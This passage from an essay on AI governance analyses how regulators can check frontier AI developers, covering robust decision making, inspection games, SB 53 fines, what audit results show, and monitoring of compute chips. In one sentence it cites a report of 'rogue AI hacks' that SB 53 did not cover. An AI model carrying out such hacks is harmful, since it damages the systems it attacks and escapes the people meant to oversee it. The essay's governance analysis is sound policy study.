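In practice, someone must first list the measures and estimate how each would perform in each scenario, which can be the hardest part of the decision. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making (RDM) for this work around 2000. RDM tests candidate policies over many possible futures to find where each fails, without first requiring agreement on a forecast. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that such methods help mainly with structuring a decision and less with making the final choice.

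RDM begins with four lists: the uncertainties that the decision-maker doesn't control, the options, the relationships that connect them to results, and the goals. For the outside check that costs 3 units and could prevent a loss of 1,000, the uncertainties are p, the chance that a fault gets past the developer, and d, the chance that the check gets it fixed. The options are to buy the check or not. The relationship is that the check yields p × d × 1,000 − 3, and the goal is a result above zero.

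The next step is to replace the best guesses for p and d with ranges, say 0.5% to 10% for p and 2% to 50% for d, and calculate the result for thousands of combinations. Real studies use far bigger models. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a mixture of both. They simulated a population of energy users under 1,611 combinations of assumptions and calculated each policy's regret under each combination.

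The analyst then looks for the conditions under which an option fails. In these ranges, the check never pays if d is below 3%, however many faults there are, or if p is below 0.6%, however good the evaluator is. The check therefore wastes money on developers that hide their faults well and on those that have hardly any. Knowing this is more useful to a funder than an average over all the cases.

Analysts need a computer to find such patterns when there are more than a few uncertainties. Helgeson describes a study of southern California's water supply with 16 uncertain inputs and 24 possible strategies. The software summarized the main plan's failures as two groups of conditions, defined by just three of the inputs. The region built too much supply in one group and too little in the other. The two groups contained 75% of the failures, but nearly four in ten of the cases in them were successes.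 A description simple enough for a committee to use may therefore leave out a lot.

Once people know where an option fails, they can try to revise it. Suppose a check that costs 5 units instead of 3 also gives the evaluator the developer's internal test records, and this raises d from 2% to 10% for a developer that hides its faults. With p at 10%, the 5-unit check prevents an expected loss of 10 units and so pays for itself, which the 3-unit check did not.

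The last step is to show the trade-offs. With an open developer, for whom d is 30% under either version, the cheaper check breaks even when p is 1% and the more expensive one when p is about 1.7%. The more expensive check is thus a kind of insurance against concealment, but it wastes some money on careful developers. RDM doesn't settle whether the protection is worth that money. Robalino and Lempert similarly mapped the probabilities at which each climate policy was better, so that readers could find their own opinion on the map. The mixture was better when both serious climate damage and certain market failures were at least moderately likely.

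A revised option can also change over time. Helgeson gives the example of a plan for Amsterdam's airport in which a rise of more than 10% in aircraft emissions would trigger higher landing fees for more polluting planes. A regulator could likewise start with light checks and write down in advance what would make it tighten them. But someone has to notice the trigger. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, warns that when everyone involved has reasons for secrecy, a warning sign may appear only when it is already time to act. A trigger that relies on a developer's own reports may never go off if the developer conceals breaches.

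### What analysts have done for AI

Almost no formal work of this kind seems to exist on AI policy. The LessWrong proposal calls for it because its author had seen no computational modelling of many futures in AI governance. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends RDM to frontier developers and others, arguing that plans built on a single forecast lead to gridlock or overconfidence, but it does not include a model. Mengesha's own proposal is a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file what they would do in specified emergencies. The filings would give future modellers something better than guesses about how these organisations respond.

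Other work uses parts of the method. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) drew lessons for the US government from a series of RAND exercises built on one imagined crisis. Their suggestions included better biological surveillance and early warning. An exercise like this can reveal problems nobody had thought to model, but it covers very few futures. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) describes a way to find the point at which a university's published rules break down as AI goes from assisting people to replacing them. This approach analyzes documents, so it can't show whether anyone obeys the rules.

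Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that these methods can repair relations between experts, decision-makers and the public, but for AI this is still only a hope. A model of developers' behaviour would need figures such as d, which hardly anybody has measured. Think tanks relying on the same model would also tend to make the same mistakes, a problem raised in the LessWrong proposal. The small version worked by hand may be the most that current evidence supports.

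### Objections to the cautious rules

Regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds measure Z, which relies on developers' good faith even more than X does and yields 11 if they keep their word and −12 if they don't. The best result in the good scenario is now 11, so Y's largest regret rises from 5 to 8. X's stays at 7, and Z's is 15. Minimax regret now selects X, although nothing about X or Y has changed and the rule ranks Z last. Someone who wanted X could get it chosen by proposing Z. Helgeson notes a similar effect in RDM, where adding a policy to the list can change the conditions under which an existing one counts as a failure.

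Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to give up regret and use robust satisficing with a fixed acceptable level, which doesn't change when a new option is added. They add that a catastrophe is bad whatever the alternatives were. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be just as catastrophic if nobody could have prevented it. In defence of regret, they quote Lempert and two co-authors, who want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". That matters to officials who must answer for their choices, but Mogensen and Thorstad seem right that it matters less when the worst result is a disaster. A decision-maker who uses regret should fix the list of options beforehand and include only those that somebody might really adopt.

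A fixed acceptable level has its own fault in that it ignores how far a measure falls short. If breaking even is acceptable, a measure that yields 1, 1 and −1,000 in three scenarios beats one that yields 5, −1 and −1, because it does better than break even in two scenarios rather than one. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, a philosophical defence of methods for deep uncertainty, accepts that a usable procedure will neglect such information. For dangerous technology, that neglect seems too serious unless a second, much lower level rules out measures that could end in disaster.

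Critics also suspect that the rules assume probabilities without stating them. With two measures and two scenarios, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value does when each scenario has a 50% probability. (At q = 50%, X is worth 2 and Y is worth 3.) So a funder who thinks the chance of bad faith is 5% but uses minimax regret acts as if it were 50%.

Counting cases has the same problem. If the cases for the outside check are evenly spaced over the ranges above, the check is worthwhile in about 85% of them. If the range for d stops at 10% instead of 50%, that falls to about 45%, even though nobody has learned anything new about developers. Mogensen and Thorstad object that counting acceptable futures treats every future as equally likely. They offer a partial reply for analysts who count probability estimates instead. If the evidence supports no single estimate, the estimates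 are not rivals of which exactly one is true, so a count of them isn't a probability. They find the objection "harder to evade" for futures, because exactly one future will happen, and the three scenarios for developers are futures in this sense. The safest course is to report the boundary, such as "the check fails if d is below 3%", and leave out the count.

Caution can also waste money on remote cases. Maximin picks Y even if the chance of bad faith is only one in a thousand, which gives X an expected value of 7.99. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of London's flood defences, where planners had to choose a height that would last a century. Too low a wall would leave the centre open to flooding, and one too high would waste billions of pounds. Supporters of RDM can answer that it aims for reasonable results across many plausible futures, not the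 best result in the worst one, and that they favour expected value when the risks are well understood. But somebody still has to decide which futures are plausible. Open retreat and concealment both belong on the list, while a conspiracy of all the developers and all their staff could reasonably be left off.

Finally, expected value with a range of probabilities might serve the same purpose. Suppose everyone agrees that q is between 20% and 60%. The expected value of X then falls from 5.6 to 0.8 as q rises, while that of Y stays at 3. Under one rule, MaxMinEU, we choose the option with the higher minimum expected value, which is Y. Under another, HurwiczEU, we compare weighted averages of the lowest and highest expected values, and choose X if the weight on the highest is above about 46%. Mogensen and Thorstad object that both rules ignore everything between the two ends. Here, X has a higher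 expected value than Y over slightly more than half of the range of q.

But picking whatever is best over most of the range isn't safe either. Mogensen and Thorstad show this by comparing the estimates in the range to voters. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer taxes alone. The mixture wins if there is one version of it, but if there are two and its supporters divide equally, taxes win with 40%. Robust satisficing is more like letting people vote for every option they find acceptable, which avoids splitting the vote. If the minimum acceptable expected value is 2, Y is acceptable over the whole range and X only up to q = 50%, so the rule picks Y. They don't treat this rule as final, since other voting methods may be better still.

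A firm believer in expected value could reply that the range is unnecessary. Someone who finds every value from 20% to 60% equally credible has an average of 40%, which is just below 5/12, and should buy X. This is consistent, but a small change in a very rough guess would reverse the decision. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends methods for deep uncertainty by arguing that expected value may be the right standard for judging decisions and still a poor procedure for making them, because a sufficiently detailed model would take a lot of resources to build and be prone to error when data are sparse. This is plausible, but Mogensen and Thorstad find little evidence that RDM leads to better long-term decisions, because the long-term results are not yet known. For a choice between two known measures, a range and a break-even point probably provide most of what RDM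 would. RDM has more to offer when people are still working out which measures to consider.

All these rules also assume the choice of measure doesn't affect which scenario occurs. Helgeson mentions this independence as a standard requirement for setting up a decision. The assumption is doubtful here because developers may behave differently when someone is checking. If q is 30%, X is worth 4.4 and beats Y, but if buying X tempts developers to cut corners and raises q to 45%, X is worth only 2.6 and loses. Anyone using the rules should therefore estimate q separately for each measure.

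### Which rule for whom

A philanthropic funder who makes many grants can usually tolerate losing some of them, so expected value is a suitable rule, calculated with a range for q and a break-even point instead of a single guess. The funder can also divide the budget. If results rise in proportion to spending, putting 5/12 of the money into X and the rest into Y yields about 5.1 units if developers keep their word and 0.1 if they don't. The largest regret falls to 2.9, from 5 with Y alone. Expected value by itself gives no reason to split the money, but a funder who is unsure of q might reasonably give up a little expected value for this protection.

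A regulator has to answer both for trusting developers who break their word and for distrusting those who keep it, often to people who already know the outcome. Minimax regret suits this situation fairly well if the regulator publishes the list of options before calculating the regrets. If one possible outcome is a catastrophe, the regulator should first discard every option that leaves that risk too high, then compare regrets only among the rest. Regulators can also revise their rules more easily than legislators can, so they have more use for triggers written in advance.

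A legislator may get one chance in several years to pass a bill, and needs the votes of colleagues who disagree about whether developers will keep their word. Robust satisficing is the most promising rule here, because the colleagues have to agree only on the least they would accept, not on the odds. Even that may be hard, since *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* observes that groups often struggle to agree on what would be satisfactory. Zero is the easiest level to agree on, but a bill that reaches it only by being worthless won't attract many votes. So a legislator might start with the no-regret measures and raise the level until colleagues begin to withdraw their support.

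## How developers react to checks, and what a clean report shows

Developers respond to the measures that others choose, a problem London's planners did not have with the sea when choosing the height of a flood wall. When a regulator announces inspections, a developer may take more care, hide its breaches better or stop volunteering information.

### The inspection game

Game theorists began to study this problem in the 1960s, in work on arms control (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to verify that somebody is meeting a legal obligation they have an incentive to break (von Stengel, 2014). Researchers have also applied such games to tax audits, fare-dodging and pollution.

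Suppose a developer must run an expensive safety test before each release, and skipping the test saves it 10 units. If the regulator inspects that release, it discovers the omission in time to prevent any harm, and the developer pays a penalty of 40. A developer that weighs only gain and loss will comply when

D × F ≥ G

where D is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the breach. With these invented figures, D has to be at least 25%.

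For the regulator, each inspection costs 1 unit, and a skipped test that nobody notices does 20 units of harm on average.

| | Developer runs the test | Developer skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −1, developer 0 | Regulator −1, developer −30 |
| Regulator stays away | Regulator 0, developer 0 | Regulator −20, developer +10 |

No pair of fixed choices would hold for both sides. If the developer always runs the test, the regulator can save money by not inspecting. But if the regulator never inspects, the developer gains by skipping the test. That gives the regulator a reason to inspect every release, and then the developer complies again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the regulator inspects a random 25% of releases and the developer skips the test for 5% of releases. At these rates, the developer's expected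 penalty for skipping a test equals what it saves, and the harm the regulator expects from not inspecting a release (5% of 20) equals the cost of an inspection.

Some breaches remain because, if no developer broke the rules, the regulator would have no reason to pay for inspections. The 5% could also be the share of developers that cheat, so this can describe an industry in which no developer decides at random.

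If the penalty F doubles to 80, the regulator needs to inspect only 12.5% of releases, but developers still skip 5% of the tests because that share depends on the regulator's costs. Halving the cost of an inspection would cut the share of skipped tests to 2.5%.

A legislature can do better by fixing the inspection rate in law. If developers know that the regulator must inspect slightly more than 25% of releases, skipping the test always loses them money on average, so they stop. The regulator's average loss per release, counting both inspections and harm, falls from 1 unit to just over 0.25. This is politically difficult to sustain because the regulator has to keep inspecting companies that hardly ever break the rule, and somebody looking for savings will notice that the inspections rarely find violations.

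Inspections have to be random because a developer that knows which releases the regulator will inspect needs to behave well only on those. Von Stengel builds on an older game in which the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. If a developer can tell by counting that the regulator has used up the year's inspections by June, it can misbehave until January without being inspected.

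Real inspectors also miss things. If an inspection finds a skipped test only half the time, the regulator must inspect 50% of releases instead of 25%, and the equilibrium share of breaches doubles to 10%. If it finds one only a fifth of the time, even inspecting every release isn't enough to deter a breach, because a fifth of 40 is less than 10. Delay matters too. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (2002), Rothenstein and Zamir model inspections that can err and assume that the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the time between a violation and its detection. That seems a reasonable first approximation for a developer that uses a poorly tested model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it.

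All this assumes a developer with no scruples. A developer that keeps its word would run the test anyway, and one that gives in to pressure may be able to avoid the penalty by openly rewriting its promise, because doing so isn't a breach.

### What a $1 million fine can deter

California's SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to the law firm MoFo (2025), the penalty covers four kinds of breach: failing to publish or send a required document, making a statement that the law forbids, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own safety framework. The maximum fine by itself would deter breaches worth up to $1 million to the developer if detection were certain, but only those worth up to $100,000 if the chance of detection were 10%.

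Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million in less than eight minutes. Revenue doesn't measure the gain from a breach, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. But suppose skipping a safeguard brings a release forward by a week, and the week is worth $50 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $500 million for the expected penalty to equal the gain.

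The 10% is a guess. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, saying that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims about them. But they too think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

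The law is unclear about how the state should count violations, which may matter as much as the cap. If a court treated each day of a three-month breach as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $90 million. But some incidents may not count as violations at all. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, so it carried no penalty under that law.

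California legislators considered larger penalties. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, capped penalties for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the compute used, and for later violations at 30%, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. For a model whose compute cost $1 billion, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million. Even a $300 million fine would not deter the $50 million breach at a 10% chance of detection. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would deter it, since the maximum fine would be about $2 billion for a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

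Gallagher concludes that SB 53's maximum penalty does little to deter companies of this size. That seems right about the fine alone, but a developer that breaks its word can lose much more.

### What else a developer can lose

F in the deterrence condition should include everything a developer loses if it is caught. Companies mention loss of reputation most, but it is hard to value. xAI visibly broke its published honesty limit and kept selling models, so customers may not care much about a breach that does not harm them. They are likely to care more if a developer has lied to them about security. Staff may care too, and researchers with rare skills can easily find another employer.

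Contracts can tie a developer's revenue to its reputation. A bank or government department can make a clean audit a condition of buying, and can end the contract if the developer has deceived the auditor. This needs no new law, though a buyer that depends on one developer's model will hesitate to end the contract.

An advantage of liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, is that the amount owed grows with the damage. Liability might have done more in California, but Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators traded away liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Developers can still face ordinary lawsuits, but victims have to prove what caused the harm, and no company can pay more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion could lose no more than that, even if it caused a trillion dollars of damage.

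A power to block releases avoids this problem because the regulator can use it before the harm occurs. It also removes much of the gain from a breach, since a developer that skips a test to release a week earlier gains nothing if the regulator then holds the model back for a month. However, it does little about a model that the developer uses only internally, and a regulator who blocks a safe model deprives the public of it.

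All of these losses except the blocked release usually depend on somebody finding out. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of being caught, in which case it would pay a $1 million fine and lose contracts worth $200 million. Its expected loss is $20.1 million. Doubling the fine would add $0.1 million, while doubling the chance of detection would add $20.1 million. Someone with limited political support for a bill might therefore do better to use it to secure access for inspectors than to raise the fine, unless the fine could be made many times larger.

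### Who agrees to a check

Whether a developer is willing to accept a check can be informative. In what economists call screening, one side offers a deal that only people of a certain kind will find worth taking, and learns who is of that kind from who accepts. Here the deal is a check with a reward for accepting it, such as a government contract.

Let b be the reward, and suppose that the check costs an honest developer h and a dishonest one k. The costs differ because a dishonest developer risks exposure as well as lost time. Only honest developers accept if

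h ≤ b < k

For example, with b at 10, h at 4 and k at 15, accepting the check is good evidence of honesty. If the check is so weak that h is 1 and k is 2, everyone accepts it, so nobody learns anything from their acceptance. If a check puts so many secrets at risk that h is 12, even honest developers refuse.

A developer's response to a check seldom proves whether it is concealing something. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer is concealing something, and that 95% of honest developers would accept a certain check but only half of concealers would. Acceptance then lowers the chance of concealment to about 12%, while refusal raises it to about 71%. Regulators should be careful with the 71% figure, because it falls quickly if honest developers often refuse too. If 30% of honest developers refuse because they want to protect their model weights, refusal raises the chance only to about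 29%.

The White House accord looks like a weak check because it lets developers choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. Developers have little reason not to sign, so signing should hardly change anyone's opinion of them.

A compulsory check removes this signal, because a company that accepts an audit the law requires reveals nothing about its honesty. In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that will require yearly audits of the largest AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). Losing the signal is probably worthwhile, since a voluntary check misses the companies that refuse it. Companies can still distinguish themselves by offering more than the law requires, such as letting an auditor choose which internal records to read.

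### How much a clean report should change one's mind

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer is concealing breaches, and that an honest developer passes an audit 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, the auditor raises a false alarm or mistakes an accident for deceit. Among 100 such developers, 20 conceal breaches and 80 are honest, and 76 of the honest ones pass. If concealers pass a weak audit 90% of the time, 18 of them also pass, so 18 of the 94 clean reports belong to concealers. A clean report from a weak audit therefore lowers the chance of concealment only from 20% to about 19%.

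If concealers pass a stronger audit 60% of the time, 12 of the 88 developers with clean reports are concealers, so the chance that a developer with a clean report is a concealer falls to about 14%. For a single clean report to lower that chance to 5%, concealers would have to pass the audit only 20% of the time.

| How often concealers pass | Chance of concealment after a clean report | Chance of concealment after a bad report |
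|---|---|---|
| 90% (weak audit) | 19% | 33% |
| 60% (strong audit) | 14% | 67% |
| 20% (very strong audit) | 5% | 80% |

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

odds after a clean report = odds before × (concealers' pass rate ÷ honest developers' pass rate)

A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A clean report from the strong audit multiplies those odds by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The multiplier is the same whatever someone believed at first, so a clean report doesn't settle a large disagreement. Someone who began at 10% would end at about 7%, and someone who began at 60% would end at about 49%.

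Several clean reports are better than one, but perhaps not by much. Three strong audits in a row would lower the chance from 20% to about 6% if their errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a developer that has found a way to deceive an auditor can use it again. Changing the auditor or the tests each time would help.

A clean report is also weaker evidence if the developer could have hidden a bad result. Suppose a developer that fails one strong audit can quietly commission a second and publish only the one it passes. Concealers then get a clean report 84% of the time, and honest developers almost always do. A published pass lowers the chance of concealment only to about 17%, even though each audit is as strong as before. A simple fix would require the developer to announce each audit before it starts and the auditor to report the result, whatever it is. This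 wouldn't ensure that an auditor paid by the developer is candid.

Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, where an investigator must balance false alarms against missed violations. An auditor can make a clean report more informative by failing developers on weaker evidence. If concealers pass 30% of the time and honest developers 80%, a clean report lowers the chance that a developer is concealing something to about 9%, but 16 of the 80 honest developers fail instead of 4. Even with the strong audit in the table, a third of bad reports are about honest developers, which is a good reason to treat a bad report as grounds for closer investigation rather than proof of guilt.

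An audit can make a developer behave better even if readers learn little from its report. The strong audit catches 40% of concealers and the weak one 10%, so the strong audit should deter any breach that gains the developer less than 40% of what it would lose if caught. If the prospect of the strong audit halves the share of concealers from 20% to 10% before the auditor arrives, a clean report then lowers the chance that the developer is a concealer to about 7%. About three quarters of the fall from 20% to 7% comes from deterrence, which the report doesn't show.

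### Experiments on control and fines

Checks may also make people behave worse. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published the best-known experiment on this in 2006, as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One person, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to a partner, the principal, who received double that number. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. When the minimum was 10, agents gave about 23 points on average if left free and about 17.5 if the principal imposed it, whereas a purely selfish agent would have given nothing if left free and 10 if not. Many agents seem to have taken the minimum as a sign of distrust.

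Later results are less discouraging for regulators. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants. Control again made some people give less, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum. In an extension, 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, and there the loss did outweigh the benefit. People may therefore express more resentment of control when doing so costs them nothing, whereas a company deciding whether to cooperate with a regulator usually has money at stake.

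Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that the evidence differs between countries and suggest that institutions may affect how people react to control. Who imposes the control could matter too. In one laboratory comparison, the aversion did not persist when the control came from a third party with no share in the proceeds. This slightly favours an outside inspector over a rival or a customer.

Fines can backfire in another way. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks they only counted the parents who arrived late. In the fifth week, six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. At the start of the seventeenth week, these centres dropped the fine without explanation.

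After the fine began, late arrivals by parents at the six centres rose from an average of 8 per centre each week to about 16. In the last four weeks, after the fine ended, the average was about 19. Late arrivals at the other four centres did not change noticeably.

One explanation is that parents had come to see lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini prefer an explanation based on what parents learned from the fine. The contract hadn't mentioned lateness, so parents who were often late had to worry about an unknown and possibly severe response, such as the centre refusing to keep the child. Once the centre announced a small fine, they had reason to think this was the worst that could happen. Removing the fine could not restore their earlier uncertainty.

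SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation could have the same effect. A developer that had feared an unspecified response from California now knows the largest fine it could face for one violation. The cap is about 0.018% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in its third quarter, while the fine in Haifa was about 0.18% of an average monthly salary in Israel. If the Haifa result applies, a legislator who accepts a token penalty in the hope of raising it later may do harm in the meantime.

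This result may not apply generally. Gneezy and Rustichini say that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness. Later survey experiments, which asked people to imagine a similar day-care centre, found that fines reduced lateness. Lateness also fell in a French city that fined late parents, unlike in Haifa. The French fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could still exclude the child. A penalty scaled to a developer's turnover and backed by a power to block releases would be closer to the French scheme than to Haifa's.

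### From individuals to companies

A company's directors have to consider its finances and can ask lawyers to calculate the cost of a fine. A company is therefore more likely than a student in a laboratory experiment to treat a small fine as a price, and less likely to forgo money out of resentment. But individuals answer an evaluator's questions, and a safety researcher who feels under suspicion may answer only what the evaluator asked.

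The loss of such candour could cancel the benefit of a check. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest developer volunteers 20 safety problems a year and that compulsory inspections would find 5 others. If the inspections make it volunteer a quarter fewer, the regulator learns of no more problems than before and has paid for the inspectors. If a concealing developer volunteers only 2 problems a year, the same reduction removes just half a problem, so the regulator learns of more even if inspections find only 3. Nobody seems to have measured how much developers' candour falls when checks become compulsory, and laboratory games between students are a poor basis for guessing.

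Defenders of compulsory checks reply that honest companies need them as protection against careless rivals. If a test costs a developer 10 units to run, and the developer also loses 15 units of sales to a rival that skips it, a rule requiring both to run the test saves the honest developer 15 units. That developer should welcome the rule even if the paperwork costs it a few units. Gallagher notes that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, suggesting that it would require every company to explain how it evaluates and reduces the risks of its models.

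This reply works only if the check covers the rivals and is hard to cheat. A California rule may not reach a developer that serves its customers from abroad. A weak check is worse for an honest company than no check, because the company pays for a real test while its rival gets by with a cheaper one that only looks real. Large companies may support an expensive rule because smaller ones can't afford it, so their endorsement doesn't prove that the rule protects honest developers.

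A regulator can make a check less likely to offend a company, without weakening the check, by selecting companies at random. A company selected this way has no reason to think that the inspector suspects it. Analysis of the inspection game also supports random selection, for other reasons.

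## Testing compute monitoring

Random inspections work only if the inspector has a complete list of places to inspect. Compute monitoring, which tracks AI chips from the factory to the training run, could provide much of that list. Its main attraction is that companies other than the developer hold much of the information, especially about the early steps.

### From the factory to the training run

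The number of chips leaving the factories and who buys them are the easiest things to record. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a few suppliers make the memory and machinery those factories need. Each of these companies keeps its own records, which an inspector could compare. Hiding 30,000 chips would mean falsifying the records of several companies in different countries. Most of these companies have no stake in whether developers keep their promises, although some developers, such as Google, design their own chips.

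However, chip sellers have their own interests. In 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasted this with a Financial Times investigation, which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Huang was acknowledging to senators that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China. A register of chips should therefore rely on factory and shipping records as well as the seller's statements.

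Knowing who bought a chip doesn't show where it is now. One way to check is to time a signal. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further off, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The weak point is the secret key behind the signature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anybody who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

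Such a check is cheap but imprecise. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that updating the chips' software might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The check can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a Georgetown University estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. Inspectors could instead visit, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if the owners let the inspectors in.

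Neither method reveals who is using a chip, and many developers rent theirs. To identify these users, data centres and cloud companies would have to report their large customers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the newer American rules focus on computing power overseas. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). This is roughly the power of 750 H100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2022. Nvidia has also begun asking neoclouds, companies that buy its chips and rent them out, for lists of their customers before it allocates any chips.

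A cloud company's report is better evidence than a developer's own, but some cloud companies have invested in the developers they serve. Google and SpaceX run their own large data centres, so a report on who uses those would come from the developer itself.

The next step is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre logs its chips' work, lets somebody verify the log, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. The log comes from the data centre or the developer, so this step relies on their honesty unless somebody checks samples, for example by rerunning a declared piece of work to see whether the result matches.

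Finally, the verifier has to distinguish training from other work, especially inference, which is running a finished model for its users. Power consumption gives some indication, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it would be enough against an owner who wanted to deceive. They think limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips is more promising. A group of, say, 128 chips could then still answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Another proposal is a secure processor beside each chip that compares the chip's memory with the declared work.

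| Step | Who supplies the data | Reliance on the developer's honesty | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales | Factories, their suppliers, chip designers | Little, unless the developer designs its own chips | Companies already hold the records |
| Location | The chip and timing servers, or inspectors | Little, if the chip resists tampering | Works roughly to the level of a country |
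| Cloud reporting | Data centres and cloud companies | Little for rented chips, heavy for a developer's own | US rules cover some foreign customers |
| Compute accounting | Logs from the data centre or developer | Heavy, unless somebody re-runs samples | Needs trusted places to do the re-running |
| Telling training from other work | Devices fitted to the chips, or inspectors | Depends on how well the devices resist tampering | Mostly prototypes |

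Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they had examined needed years of research before use. Barnett still describes the methods for telling training from inference as early work. But both papers consider governments that try to cheat. A company has fewer resources than a state, and its own government can send inspectors with legal powers into its buildings. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so domestic monitoring may be possible sooner than international monitoring.

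### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips in a training run is the total computation divided by what one chip does in the time available:

N = C ÷ (s × t)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds). This assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. Newer chips are faster, so the run would need fewer of them.

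Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Barnett cites estimates of this improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The range is probably so wide partly because researchers measure different abilities and count different kinds of improvement, such as better data. If an ability initially takes N chips and r is the yearly factor, it takes N ÷ r^k chips after k years. The middle row below is only an illustration.

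| Yearly fall in compute needed | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 32,000 | 11,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 10 times | 32,000 | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |
| 60 times | 32,000 | 540 | 9 | Less than 1 |

At the slowest rate, an inspector who can find every group of 1,200 chips could still find such a run three years from now. At the fastest rate, a single chip could complete the run in about two weeks, and no register of chips could prevent it. A regulator should be wary of any monitoring plan that depends on one figure from this range.

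These figures are for a fixed level of ability. The most capable models will probably still need very large numbers of chips, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to make their models more capable. Monitoring can therefore remain useful for watching the leading developers long after it can no longer contain the abilities they had in 2026. Which use matters more depends on whether the main danger comes from having the best model or from reaching some fixed level of ability, such as being able to help make a biological weapon.

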